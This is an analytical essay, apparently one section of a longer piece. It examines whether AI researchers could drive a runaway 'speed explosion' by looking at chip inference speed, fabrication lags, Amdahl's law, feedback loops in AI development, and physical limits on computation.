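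Engineers can get past the limit of one chip by splitting a model across many chips, so that each reads only its share of the weights. But the chips must combine their partial results several times in every layer of the network before the next calculation can start. Davies and colleagues estimate that a single user of Llama 3 405B would get 86 tokens per second from 8 chips, 290 from 32 and 776 from 128, which is about nine times the speed from 16 times as many chips.

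Much of the shortfall comes from waiting for messages. Davies and colleagues assume three exchanges per layer, each taking 1.5 microseconds in a large system. Over the model's 126 layers, these add up to 0.57 milliseconds per token, or 44% of the total time at 776 tokens per second. Even with infinitely fast memory, this system could generate at most about 1,800 tokens per second.

Adding too many chips can make a model slower. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) derives the number of chips that maximizes speed when cost does not matter. For Llama 3 70B, its simplest formula gives 26 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, which generate about 236 tokens per second. With 100 chips, the speed falls to about 160 tokens per second because each exchange of data involves more chips.

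The same formula tests the premise that better hardware means proportionately faster thought. Doubling the memory bandwidth of the H100s would raise the top speed by only 31%, from 236 to about 310 tokens per second. Halving the communication delay as well would raise it to 472, twice the original speed. So the premise can hold for language models, but only if designers improve memory and communication together, not just "computer power" in general.

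### How fast is that compared with a person?

Some specialised chips avoid much of this delay. Cerebras makes processors from whole silicon wafers, and *WaferLLM* (2025) puts the memory bandwidth of such designs at tens of petabytes per second, thousands of times that of an ordinary AI chip. But the model's weights have to fit in the memory on the wafer. Ma and Patterson report that language models soon became too large for it, and that both Cerebras and its competitor Groq had to add external memory.

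People speak at about 150 words a minute, or 3.3 tokens per second. The table compares this with several figures for language models:

| Model and hardware | Tokens per second for one user | Multiple of human speech | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-weight model on a phone | 19 | 6 | calculated limit |
| Llama 3 70B, fastest service on NVIDIA chips in 2024 | 150 | 45 | measured |
| Llama 3 405B, one user on 128 chips | 776 | 230 | modelled |
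| OpenAI's GPT-Codex-5.3 on Cerebras chips, 2026 | 1,000 | 300 | advertised |

The measured speed comes from Erdil, who cites the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The OpenAI figure comes from *The Economics of LLM Inference*. Davies and colleagues expect new kinds of memory to let Llama 3 405B generate 1,500 to 2,800 tokens per second on long texts. They think reaching 10,000 would require better algorithms or smaller models, regardless of the hardware.

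Comparing a model's writing speed with human speech exaggerates the model's advantage, because people do much of their thinking without words. An engineer may see at a glance what a model works out over thousands of tokens. It is fairer to compare how long each takes to finish the same job. Suppose a task takes an engineer eight hours and a model a million tokens. At 100 tokens per second, the model needs 2.8 hours and is about three times as fast as the engineer, although it writes 30 times as fast as people talk. At 1,000 tokens per second, it needs 17 minutes and is 29 times as fast as the engineer. If the model must also spend an hour running test programs, writing ten times as fast lets it finish the whole job only about three times as fast.

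Models also work through nights and weekends. A year has 8,760 hours, and a full-time employee works about 2,000 of them, so an AI that matched an engineer's hourly output would still do more than four engineer-years of work per calendar year.

### Should the chips run fast researchers or many?

The owner of a set of chips can use them to serve a few users quickly or many users slowly. When several users share a model, the chip reads each weight once and uses it for all of them, so total output rises even though each user waits longer. In Davies and colleagues' model, 128 chips running Llama 3 405B on a book-length text could give one user 743 tokens per second, or about 380 users 42 tokens per second each. Going from one user to 380 would multiply the total output by 22 and divide each user's speed by 18.

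That comparison overstates the cost of speed, because a fast system can also serve more than one user. In Erdil's simple model, Llama 3 70B at its maximum speed is ten times as fast as at its cheapest setting, and costs about 2.6 times as much per token. A fixed budget would then pay for one twenty-sixth as many researchers, each running ten times as fast. The real cost of speed is higher than this estimate, because the model leaves out the cost of storing each user's text and limits on network capacity.

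Whether ten times the speed is worth 26 times fewer researchers depends on how well research can be divided among people. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, argues that it divides badly, and that 10,000 people working for one year probably cannot beat 1,000 working on the same problem for ten. His reasons are that important ideas are rare, some efforts do not go faster with more people, and researchers have to wait for the results of one experiment before designing the next. As evidence he notes that computing hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970 and the number of computer scientists had grown 20-fold, without an equally radical improvement in AI.

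In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden estimate how much AI software research would speed up with more researchers or with faster ones. They assume that doubling the number of researchers raises their combined effective labour by only 52%, because some work is duplicated, while doubling their speed doubles it. They also assume that experiments need computing power, which stays fixed, so the rate of progress grows only with the square root of effective labour. Under these assumptions, 30 times as many researchers would make progress 2.8 times as fast, and the same number of researchers working 30 times faster would make it 5.5 times as fast.

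In Sandberg's example, increasing the workforce from 1,000 researchers to 10,000 would only double the rate of progress. Making the original 1,000 ten times faster would roughly triple it.

The same assumptions can be used to decide whether chips should go toward faster researchers or more of them. With Erdil's costs, researchers running ten times faster make about 19% more progress than the group that is 26 times larger. In Davies and colleagues' more extreme case, the 380 slower researchers make about 40% more progress than the single fast one. A sensible owner would therefore buy a good deal of speed, but well short of the maximum, and spend the rest of the budget on more copies.

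Parallel work also has advantages that these numbers may not reflect. An AI chip designer with a hundred plausible layouts can have a hundred copies of itself test them at once, which shortens the search much as a faster designer would. Copies can also try different routes to a proof or look for faults in different parts of a program. They can share notes more completely than people can, although they are more likely to have the same idea or overlook the same mistake.

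### Would more copies still produce a singularity?

If better chips made AI researchers more numerous but no faster, the speed explosion would become a population explosion, as in Solomonoff's model. Suppose the number of copies rises in proportion to price-performance, which starts by doubling every two years, and researchers duplicate each other's work as much as Davidson and Houlden assume. Some of the past growth in the chip workforce would then also have been wasted, so the estimate of β, which measures how quickly the work gets harder, falls from 0.2 to 0.12. If thinking is the only input, the number of researchers becomes infinite after 6.0 years. With the same β, researchers who became faster instead of more numerous would reach infinite speed after 3.3 years.

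But this calculation assumes that enough people can finish any piece of research in an arbitrarily short time. If every doubling includes a six-month chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the one before, there can be at most two doublings a year, however many copies work on it. That would be four times the pace of Moore's law, but it would still be steady exponential growth, which never reaches infinity. If the chain took only a week, the limit would be 52 doublings a year, which would transform the world about as thoroughly as a singularity.

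Faster researchers would get through the chain itself more quickly, which is why serial speed matters so much to Yudkowsky's version of the argument. Evidence from AI chips suggests that hardware progress makes AI researchers somewhat faster but increases the number of researchers more.

### Speed from better software

AI researchers can also think faster on existing chips. The simplest method is to store each weight with less precision. At four bits per weight instead of sixteen, a 70-billion-weight model shrinks from 140 to 35 gigabytes, so the chip can read it four times as often. Developers can also train a smaller model to imitate a larger one, or divide a model into many "experts" and read only a few of them for each token. Any of these changes may make the model less capable, so the change is purely a gain in speed only if the new model's work is equally good.

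Another technique, speculative decoding, uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, as it does when reading a prompt. When the draft is right, the large model produces several tokens while reading its weights only once. Diffusion models for text go further by generating a whole passage at once and refining it in steps. Ma and Patterson note that these need more arithmetic rather than more bandwidth, so if they became good enough for research, the rapid growth in chips' arithmetic capacity would once again make thought faster.

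Some software progress makes models slower. Reasoning models improve their answers by first writing a long series of intermediate thoughts, which takes time. But a model that learns to reach the same answer in half as many tokens thinks twice as fast on any hardware.

Davidson and Houlden estimate how far software alone could accelerate AI progress if the amount of computing stayed fixed. They imagine that AI replaces every human researcher at a company with 30 equally able systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human. Their model combines three main estimates:

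- **The first jump:** these systems would immediately make software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast, with a median of 8.
- **The returns to research, r:** between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, just above the threshold of 1 for acceleration.
- **The room for improvement:** software could become between a million and 10^16 times more efficient before it reached its limits, which equals 6 to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates.

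The median for r comes from a long series of adjustments. Data on image-recognition software suggest 1.4. Davidson and Houlden raise this to 4 to account for better software also making models more capable and for improvements made after the main training. They then lower it to 1.2 because computing power would no longer be growing and the easiest discoveries would be gone. They call the model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and warn readers not to trust the exact numbers.

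Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance of more than three years' worth of AI progress in under a year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years' worth. Thirty years' worth would require a new paradigm or far more room for improvement than they expect. These figures include gains in capability, which are part of an intelligence explosion rather than a speed explosion. When they count only gains in running efficiency, they put r between 1 and 2, so progress would hold steady or accelerate.

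Very little of this progress would go into speed. Davidson and Houlden cite an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that six years' worth of progress would turn 30,000 AI researchers thinking at 30 times human speed into 30 million, each much more capable, thinking at 120 times human speed. Their number would rise a thousandfold but their speed only fourfold, which is two of the doublings in Yudkowsky's series.

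### How well does AI do AI research?

The best evidence about AI researchers in late 2026 comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, a leading AI company, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

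The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

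In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that already expected rapid progress, calculate that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance by November 2026. They now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as AI that a company would choose, with no human researchers, over the world's best human researchers without AI.

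This would satisfy the speed explosion's first premise, that human-equivalent AI researchers exist, but the loop might still fail to accelerate. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson points out that doubling the pace with extra AI labour, without a matching acceleration in computing power, rules out the view that experiments already hold research back severely. Experiments could still become a severe constraint later. He now considers early automation of AI research much more likely than he did before, but an intelligence explosion only moderately more likely, and he thinks the explosion "could go either way".

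AI is much better at some parts of research than others. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updates METR's estimates of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take humans. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it doubled every four months in the original estimates, and some abilities still improve exponentially in the update, which adds much longer tasks. A long time horizon does not imply fast work, because it is based on how long the tasks take humans, not how long they take the model.

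Models did worse when the work required judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolations from METR's time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

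These weaknesses matter for speed as well as ability. If people must still choose the research directions and judge the results, part of each round of work happens at human speed. If that part took up 10% of the original time, the whole process can never become more than ten times faster, even if AI systems do the rest instantly. METR's data also do not show how much of the acceleration at Anthropic came from models that think quickly and how much came from running many of them. The data concern research on AI software, where testing an idea does not require building a chip.

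### A late start on fast hardware

The four-year series begins with AI researchers who think exactly as fast as humans. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) gives a reason to doubt that they would start at this speed. It examines the claim, which it attributes to Solomonoff, Vinge and Moravec, that human-level AI will arrive soon after computers as powerful as a human brain become cheap. If the software is the difficult part, human-level AI could take decades longer, and hardware would keep improving in the meantime.

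In his summary of the argument, Sandberg expects an early singularity to be gradual and a late one to be abrupt. If human-level AI comes as soon as the hardware allows, the first system will need almost all the computing its builders can afford. They will have little left for extra copies or higher speed, so growth will start at roughly the pace of Moore's law. If the software comes ten years later, and price-performance has doubled every two years, the same money buys 32 times as much computing as the AI needs, so its builders can immediately run many copies, or faster ones. Sandberg therefore thinks it is hard to argue coherently for a singularity that is both late and smooth.

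The same limits determine how much of this surplus would become speed. Thirty-two times as much arithmetic would not make a language model 32 times faster if memory and communication had improved less, but it could still be enough to run many copies.

Language models already write tens or hundreds of times faster than people talk, although their research judgment is still worse than good human researchers'. An AI that matched their judgment would probably be faster than humans from its first day. If it started at the 30-fold speed that Davidson and Houlden assume, and all the other premises held, Yudkowsky's four years would shrink to about seven weeks.

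## Which parts of chip-making would not speed up?

A factory now takes more than seven weeks to make one batch of advanced chips. AI researchers thinking 30 times as fast as humans could finish a design sooner, but the machines that print, etch and heat the silicon would run no faster. Yudkowsky's series does not include time for this physical work. If the researchers must wait a fixed time for new chips after every doubling, their speed never becomes infinite, although it can still grow very quickly.

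### From a design to a working computer

A new chip begins as a description of what it should do. Engineers turn the description into a detailed circuit, decide where each part will sit on the silicon, and simulate the result to find mistakes (verification). Designing a leading AI chip this way usually takes one to three years. The work is almost entirely thinking and running software, so fast AI researchers could shorten it a great deal.

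Making the chip is almost entirely physical work. The factory builds the circuit in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, machines coat the surface, print a pattern on it with light, etch it, add new material, and heat and clean the wafer. According to EMSNow, a trade publication, the process can have up to 1,400 steps and takes about 12 weeks on average, but sometimes as long as 20. A wafer that goes through 1,400 steps in 20 weeks spends an average of 2.4 hours on each, including waits for a free machine. Factories could shorten these waits by buying spare machines, but that takes money rather than faster thinking.

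Next, the factory cuts up the wafer, packages the chips and tests them. ECIA, a trade association for electronic components, says this can add four to eight weeks. Making a chip from start to finish can take up to 26 weeks, according to EMSNow.

The first chips often have faults that the simulations missed. In a 2024 industry survey by Siemens and Wilson Research Group, only 14% of chip projects got a fully working design on the first attempt. Finding a fault is mostly thinking, but testing the correction means sending a new version through the factory. A large correction can add several months, though a small one may affect only the chip's upper layers and take less time.

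Finally, someone has to install the chips in a data centre with enough power and cooling. In 2024, xAI took 122 days to set up 100,000 NVIDIA chips in a disused factory in Memphis, which the industry considered remarkably fast.

### New processes and new factories

Many new chips use an existing manufacturing process, but smaller or faster transistors require a new process and usually new factories. C.C. Wei, who runs TSMC, the world's largest contract chip-maker, said that developing a new process, building the capacity and increasing production now takes five to seven years (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). Three months earlier, TSMC (2026) had said that a factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full production. Both times, Wei said there were no shortcuts.

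Lack of money does not explain these delays. TSMC planned to invest 60 to 64 billion dollars in 2026, its customers wanted more chips than it could make, and it was already working with builders and equipment suppliers to bring its dates forward. But TSMC's schedules show only what today's construction industry can achieve, and faster construction may be physically possible.

Developing a chip-making process takes both thought and physical trials. Engineers choose materials and machine settings, make test wafers, measure them and try again. By July 2026, nearly 90% of the test memory chips that TSMC made with its next major process, A14, were working, but TSMC still didn't expect to reach volume production until 2028.

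All this work makes chips only modestly faster. TSMC expects A14 chips to run 10% to 15% faster than those from its current leading process at the same power, and to fit almost 20% more circuitry into the same area. At that rate, doubling the speed would take five to seven new processes. Most of the improvement in AI chips therefore has to come from better designs and packaging, which need months of physical work rather than years.

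Chips have improved faster than you might expect from these lead times because companies work on several generations at once. TSMC is developing A14 while it increases production of the process before it, and plans two further versions for 2029. An AI that took over the research would, for the first few years, mostly receive chips from factories and processes that people had already planned.

### The fixed-lag model

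To see how a physical delay changes the four-year series, suppose the first doubling takes 1.5 years of thought and half a year of fabrication. Fabrication always takes half a year of calendar time, however fast the researchers think. This half-year is the fixed lag. The researchers wait for each new chip before they start designing the next.

The first doubling takes two years, as in Yudkowsky's version. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next takes nine months of thought and six of fabrication, or 15 months in total. The third takes 10.5 months and the fourth just over eight. The thinking time keeps halving, and all of it together adds up to three years. The time for n doublings is therefore

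T(n) = 0.5n + 3(1 − 2^(−n)).

If six months of each two-year doubling cannot be sped up, infinitely many doublings cannot happen in a finite time. The rest of the work shrinks as the researchers get faster and never exceeds three years in total, but every doubling adds another six months. Growth settles into one doubling every six months. After ten years the researchers have completed 14 doublings and are about 16,000 times as fast as at the start, compared with 32 times at the old pace of one doubling every two years.

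In general, if the first doubling takes a years of thought and b years of physical work, then

T(n) = bn + 2a(1 − 2^(−n)),

and the doubling time approaches b. The table keeps the first doubling at two years and varies the lag.

| Fixed lag in each doubling | Greatest possible acceleration of the cycle | Time to 1,000 times human speed | Speed after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | unlimited | 4.0 years | infinite after 4 years |
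| 1 week | 104-fold | 4.1 years | about 10^95 |
| 1 month | 24-fold | 4.7 years | about 10^22 |
| 6 months | 4-fold | 8.0 years | about 16,000 |
| 1 year | 2-fold | 12 years | 256 |
| 18 months | 1.3-fold | 16 years | 64 |

A lag of a week or a month rules out infinite speed but leaves the early years almost unchanged. It allows such high speeds after ten years that progress would hit physical limits before reaching them. A lag of a year or more makes the explosion look much more like ordinary progress. If a chip needs two full rounds of fabrication because the first version has faults, the six-month lag becomes a year, and the speed after ten years falls from about 16,000 to 256.

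In this model, rising difficulty matters much less than the lag. With the β of 0.2 estimated earlier for chips, each doubling takes about 15% more thought than the last. The total thinking time then rises from three years to 3.5, so even the latest doublings arrive only about six months later than they would at constant difficulty.

### Amdahl's law

The column on the greatest possible acceleration is an example of Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl set out in 1967 to explain why adding processors to a computer brings limited gains. If a share p of a job becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes

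1/[(1 − p) + p/s]

times faster. However large s is, the result cannot exceed 1/(1 − p). In the fixed-lag model, thinking makes up three-quarters of the first cycle, so the limit is four. Researchers at 16 times human speed already complete the cycle 3.4 times as fast as humans would. Making them a million times as fast adds only another 0.6.

Each cycle still doubles the computers' speed, so growth remains exponential, but with a shorter doubling time. Kitchen predicted this pattern in 1996.

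Some kinds of friction don't have the same effect as physical delays. The physicist and science fiction writer Gregory Benford claimed that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term" in a short comment for a collection about Vinge's singularity that Hanson put online in 1998. He meant that nothing works perfectly, so glitches and failures of power or support would interrupt any runaway. The physicist Nielsen (1998) quoted the comment in full in *Singularity* and replied that the interruptions might be temporary, or that a superintelligence might find a way around them.

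Benford's claim is too general. Suppose that breakdowns cost the researchers a fixed proportion c of their speed each year. The continuous equation for speed becomes

ds/dt = ks² − cs,

where k is about 0.347 for a two-year doubling time. If c is half of k, the breakdowns cancel half of the initial growth, but they delay infinite speed only from 2.9 years to 4.0. They prevent it only if c is at least as large as k, in which case the speed never rises in the first place. Once a runaway is under way, the s² term outgrows resistance of this kind. A fixed wait for each new chip works differently, because faster thinking does nothing to shorten it.

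### What has AI done for chip design so far?

AI already helps with the design stage. In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose and test changes to computer code, had simplified an arithmetic circuit for one of Google's future AI chips by removing some unnecessary bits. The chip's designers confirmed that the circuit still worked. The standard software that engineers use later in the process had independently found the same saving, so AlphaEvolve's change probably didn't improve the finished chip.

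Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in October 2025 that OpenAI's models had shortened the schedule for a chip it was designing with Broadcom and greatly reduced the area of some components. He said the human experts often had the same improvements on their lists but would have needed another month to get to them. He did not say how much time the models had saved overall.

An older Google system, AlphaChip, decides where to put the large blocks of a circuit. In 2024, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaChip had placed 25 blocks on the Trillium chip, using 6.2% less wire than human experts' layouts. Critics such as the chip-design researcher Igor Markov argued that existing commercial software did the job better and faster. Google's researchers replied that the critics had not trained the system properly.

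These results concern the size of a circuit, the length of its wires or the time for one task, rather than the time from an idea to a working computer. By Amdahl's law, speeding up one step can save no more than the time that step takes. If placing the blocks takes two months of a two-year cycle, doing it instantly shortens the cycle by 8%. AI systems are much better than they were in 2025 and can probably take over much more of the design work, but even instant design would not shorten the time in the factory.

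In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) expect chip research to be harder to automate than software research. Much of the knowledge passes from experienced specialists to apprentices outside AI companies, so AI developers have little data to train on. The tasks are also more varied, and an AI often cannot find out whether its idea works without a physical experiment.

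### Working ahead while the factory is busy

The fixed-lag model assumes that researchers do nothing useful while they wait for a chip, which favours the sceptic. Once each wait lasted centuries of subjective time, they would surely start on later designs in the meantime, just as TSMC already works on several processes at once.

Suppose that they can design as far ahead as they like without seeing any of the chips work. Each doubling still takes 1.5 subjective years of thought, and each improvement reaches them half a year after they finish designing it. If y(t) is the research time they have accumulated by date t, then

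dy/dt = 2^(y(t − 0.5)/1.5).

Speed still never becomes infinite, because at any moment it depends only on the work the researchers had finished half a year earlier, which was finite. But it grows far faster than exponentially. In a numerical solution, the researchers reach 1,000 times human speed after about 4.1 years and a billion times after about 4.5 years. If they wait for each chip, reaching 1,000 times human speed takes eight years.

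A lag slows the explosion substantially only if the researchers need to see one generation work before they can design the next. Simulating a chip that uses a familiar process is fairly reliable, although most first versions still have faults. Predicting how an untried material will behave after hundreds of manufacturing steps is much harder. If the researchers could reliably plan only three doublings ahead, they would settle into three doublings per lag, or one every two months if the lag is six months.

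### Could the physical work speed up as well?

Yudkowsky avoided the problem in *Sustained Strong Recursion* by assuming that the researchers' manipulators and sensors would speed up along with the chips. He suggested replacing the research function for chips with one for sensors and manipulators if their speed turned out to be the limit. The mathematics would then be the same. But whether manipulators could keep doubling in speed as chips have is a separate empirical question, and Moore's law is not evidence that they could.

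Large manipulators would soon fail to keep up. Moving a robot arm one metre in one second, from rest to rest, takes an acceleration of about 4 metres per second squared, less than half that of gravity. Moving it the same distance in a thousandth of a second takes a million times as much, about 400,000 times gravity, which would destroy any ordinary arm. Small devices need far less acceleration because they move shorter distances. A probe can move a micrometre in a thousandth of a second with the same acceleration as the arm's one-second movement.

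Robots would therefore help most with work whose pace is now set by human labour, such as constructing factories and installing computers. They could work day and night, in very large numbers. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* estimates that the world's car factories might produce between 100 million and a billion human-sized robots a year if they switched to making them. Robots would save less time in processing wafers, because machines already do nearly every step in a modern chip factory.

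Simulation can replace some physical trials, and chip engineers already rely on it. Harris, the former Intel employee, guessed in the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion* that Intel would have tried more radical designs with much more computing power. But a simulation of a new material is only as accurate as the measurements it is based on, which someone still has to make.

Running trials in parallel also saves time, up to a point. Suppose a new process involves ten decisions, each between two options, and engineers normally settle one decision with each 12-week batch of wafers. Settling all ten this way takes 120 weeks, while testing all 1,024 combinations at once takes 12. With ten options for each decision, however, there are ten billion combinations, more than any factory could test. Fast researchers could then spend decades of subjective time studying the results of each batch and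 choosing the most informative combinations for the next. They would need fewer batches, but each would still take 12 weeks.

The AI researcher Richard Loosemore gives a more general reply in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011). He accepts that some experiments may depend on slow processes such as growing a silicon crystal, but suggests that a clever experimenter might get the same information from a much smaller and quicker experiment. Some physics supports this idea, because heat takes about a hundredth of the time to spread through a layer a tenth as thick.

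Loosemore also argues that research today clearly has too few good scientists. He thinks it would be a strange coincidence if laboratories were also already running experiments as fast as possible. He expects more scientists to find faster methods, so he doesn't think a physical limit would stop AI systems from becoming 100 or even 1,000 times as capable as humans.

It is less of a coincidence than Loosemore suggests that equipment and scientists are both in short supply at the same time, because a well-run laboratory divides its budget so that an extra dollar produces about as much progress whichever it is spent on. Making thought abundant will then leave equipment as the main constraint. Loosemore is right that experiments could go faster than they do now, but this does not show that they could go 1,000 times faster.

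Even modest improvements would restore the infinity if they never stopped. If the half-year lag became 10% shorter with each doubling, the lags would add up to five years. With the three years of thought, speed would become infinite after eight years. The lag would be down to about a day by the 50th doubling and about seven minutes by the 100th. If the lag stopped shrinking at some minimum, such as a day, speed would keep doubling at that interval instead of becoming infinite.

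### Three feedback loops

The delays differ greatly between the parts of AI development, which Davidson and colleagues separate into three loops. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms and training methods of AI systems. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research and design work of companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML, which makes the machines that print chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots do everything needed to make more chips, from mining the raw materials to building and running the factories.

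They measure progress in effective compute, which counts an improvement in software as if it were extra hardware. Their estimates assume that regulation, conflict and other human obstacles do not interfere:

| Loop | Main delay today | Chance that the loop accelerates on its own | Remaining room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 3 months to train a new leading model | about 50% | about 10^13-fold |
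| Chip technology | many months to bring new technology into factories and make a stock of chips | about 65% | about a million-fold |
| Chip production | years to build new factories | about 80% | about 100,000-fold on Earth, and a billion-fold more using all the Sun's energy |

Only the chip technology loop resembles Yudkowsky's argument. The chip production loop makes more chips rather than better ones, so by itself it would lead to a population explosion. It is the slowest of the three to start but the most likely to accelerate, because twice as many robots can build roughly twice as many robots and factories, and any improvement in the robots' design would add to that. 80,000 Hours expects the loops that involve chips and robots to take five to 20 years to transform the world, rather than a few months.

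The delay in the chip technology loop depends on how many new chips the researchers need. Davidson and colleagues say a factory can start making a new design within weeks, but they estimate that making as many chips as already exist would take about a year. A speed explosion doesn't require replacing every existing chip, because if the researchers received the first batch, they could move onto the faster machines while everyone else waited.

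Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software research first, then chip technology and finally chip production. An early surge in software could therefore produce AI systems that shorten the delays in the later stages. In their fastest scenario, the surge comes before chip research is fully automated, so the hardware loops are already fast when they begin. In a more gradual scenario, software progress slows early because of diminishing returns, and the hardware loops start with delays close to today's.

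Davidson and colleagues find it conceivable that effective compute could eventually double daily, because fruit flies can double their numbers, and therefore their total brainpower, in days. They admit that a fly's brain cannot run many different programs as a computer chip can, and that making such flexible hardware might take longer. They are least sure about chip technology, where the pace would depend on how quickly factories could make the new chips.

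The million-fold improvement they allow for chip technology is about 20 doublings. If all of it went into speed, those doublings would take 13 years in the fixed-lag model with a half-year lag, and slightly more than four years with a one-day lag.

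## Where would the laws of physics stop the process?

The estimate that chip technology could improve about a million-fold comes from a physical limit on energy. Physics also limits how quickly matter can change state, how much information it can hold, how fast signals travel and how fast heat escapes. Together these limits rule out infinite speed, but the strictest still allows about eight doublings and the loosest more than a hundred.

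### The energy cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat,

E = k_B T ln 2,

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature. A bit has two possible values before erasure and one afterwards. The basic laws of motion never merge two states into one, so the lost distinction has to pass into the random motion of nearby atoms, which is heat. At 27°C, or 300 kelvin, the minimum is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules.

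Today's chips use far more energy than Landauer's minimum. According to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), switching a logic gate takes at least 10^−16 joules, about 35,000 times the minimum, and sending a bit across a chip takes about 200 million times the minimum. Some of the extra energy is needed for reliability, because thermal noise would keep flipping a bit stored with only the minimum. Reliable storage probably needs 10 to 100 times as much.

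Cooling the computer does not avoid the limit. Amir (2026), in *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics*, reports on a superconducting memory bit that flips using about five times the minimum energy at −269°C. At that temperature, the minimum is about 1/72 of its room-temperature value. But even a perfect refrigerator would use enough power to cancel that saving exactly, and real refrigerators use more.

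A computer can avoid Landauer's limit by not erasing anything. An ordinary AND gate turns two bits into one, so its output doesn't always reveal its inputs. A reversible gate keeps enough information to run backwards. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that reversible steps can carry out any computation. The machine copies out its answer, then runs in reverse to clear its memory.

Practical progress has been modest. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* describes Ice River, a test chip from the start-up Vaire Computing that reuses part of the energy from each operation in the next. TechRadar's *More like a pendulum than a hammer* puts the saving at around 30%, or about half a doubling in efficiency.

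### How much room do present chips have?

Ho and colleagues estimated the limit for current technology, in which chips represent bits as electric charge and lose most of the energy at each switch. They added the energy needed to switch transistors to the energy needed to charge the wires between them. They drew random values from plausible ranges, such as 30 to 3,000 switches per 4-bit operation and a supply voltage of 0.1 to 0.6 volts, compared with about 0.7 volts today.

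"Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors" gives a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule for the maximum efficiency of CMOS chips, about 200 times that of NVIDIA's H100 after adjusting for precision. One standard deviation is a factor of five either way, so the remaining improvement could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold. The estimate excludes reversible logic, optical connections and designs that calculate inside the memory, so computers that use these could exceed it.

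Engineers have already made some of this improvement. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that efficiency doubles about every two years. At that rate, human engineers would reach the central estimate around 2038, 16 years after the H100 came out. By late 2026 they would have completed two of the 7.7 doublings, leaving about a 50-fold improvement for AI researchers.

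New manufacturing processes account for only part of the improvement in AI chips' efficiency. Lee (2026), in *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room*, reports that IBM's "sub-1 nanometre" process, announced in June 2026, fits in nearly twice as many transistors as its 2021 process and is up to 70% more efficient. That is an efficiency gain of at most about 11% a year, compared with about 40% for AI chips. The process's name makes its transistors sound closer to the size of atoms than they are, since the gates in a "3-nanometre" process are about 48 nanometres apart.

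For computing beyond this technology, Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates how far today's chips are from Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. If an 8-bit operation erases about ten bits, the limit is 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, three million times the 10^13 that chips achieve now. Reaching it would take 21 or 22 doublings of efficiency, and reversible computing could go further.

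### One kilogram of matter

Energy also limits how quickly anything can change. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that a quantum system with average energy E above its lowest possible energy needs at least

t = h/4E

to change into a fully distinguishable state, where h is Planck's constant (6.63 × 10^−34 joule seconds). An operation that flips a bit has to make such a change, so a computer with energy E can perform at most 4E/h of them per second. For a long sequence of different states the maximum is half as high, or about 3 × 10^33 per second for each joule. Real matter should fall a little short, because *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) proves that a system with some probability of being in every possible state, as anything warm has, cannot reach the bound.

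In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd applied the bound to a one-kilogram computer the size of a laptop. By E = mc², a kilogram contains 9 × 10^16 joules, which allows 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Hutter cites estimates of 10^15 to 10^16 operations per second for the human brain. Getting from the higher estimate to Lloyd's limit would take 115 doublings.

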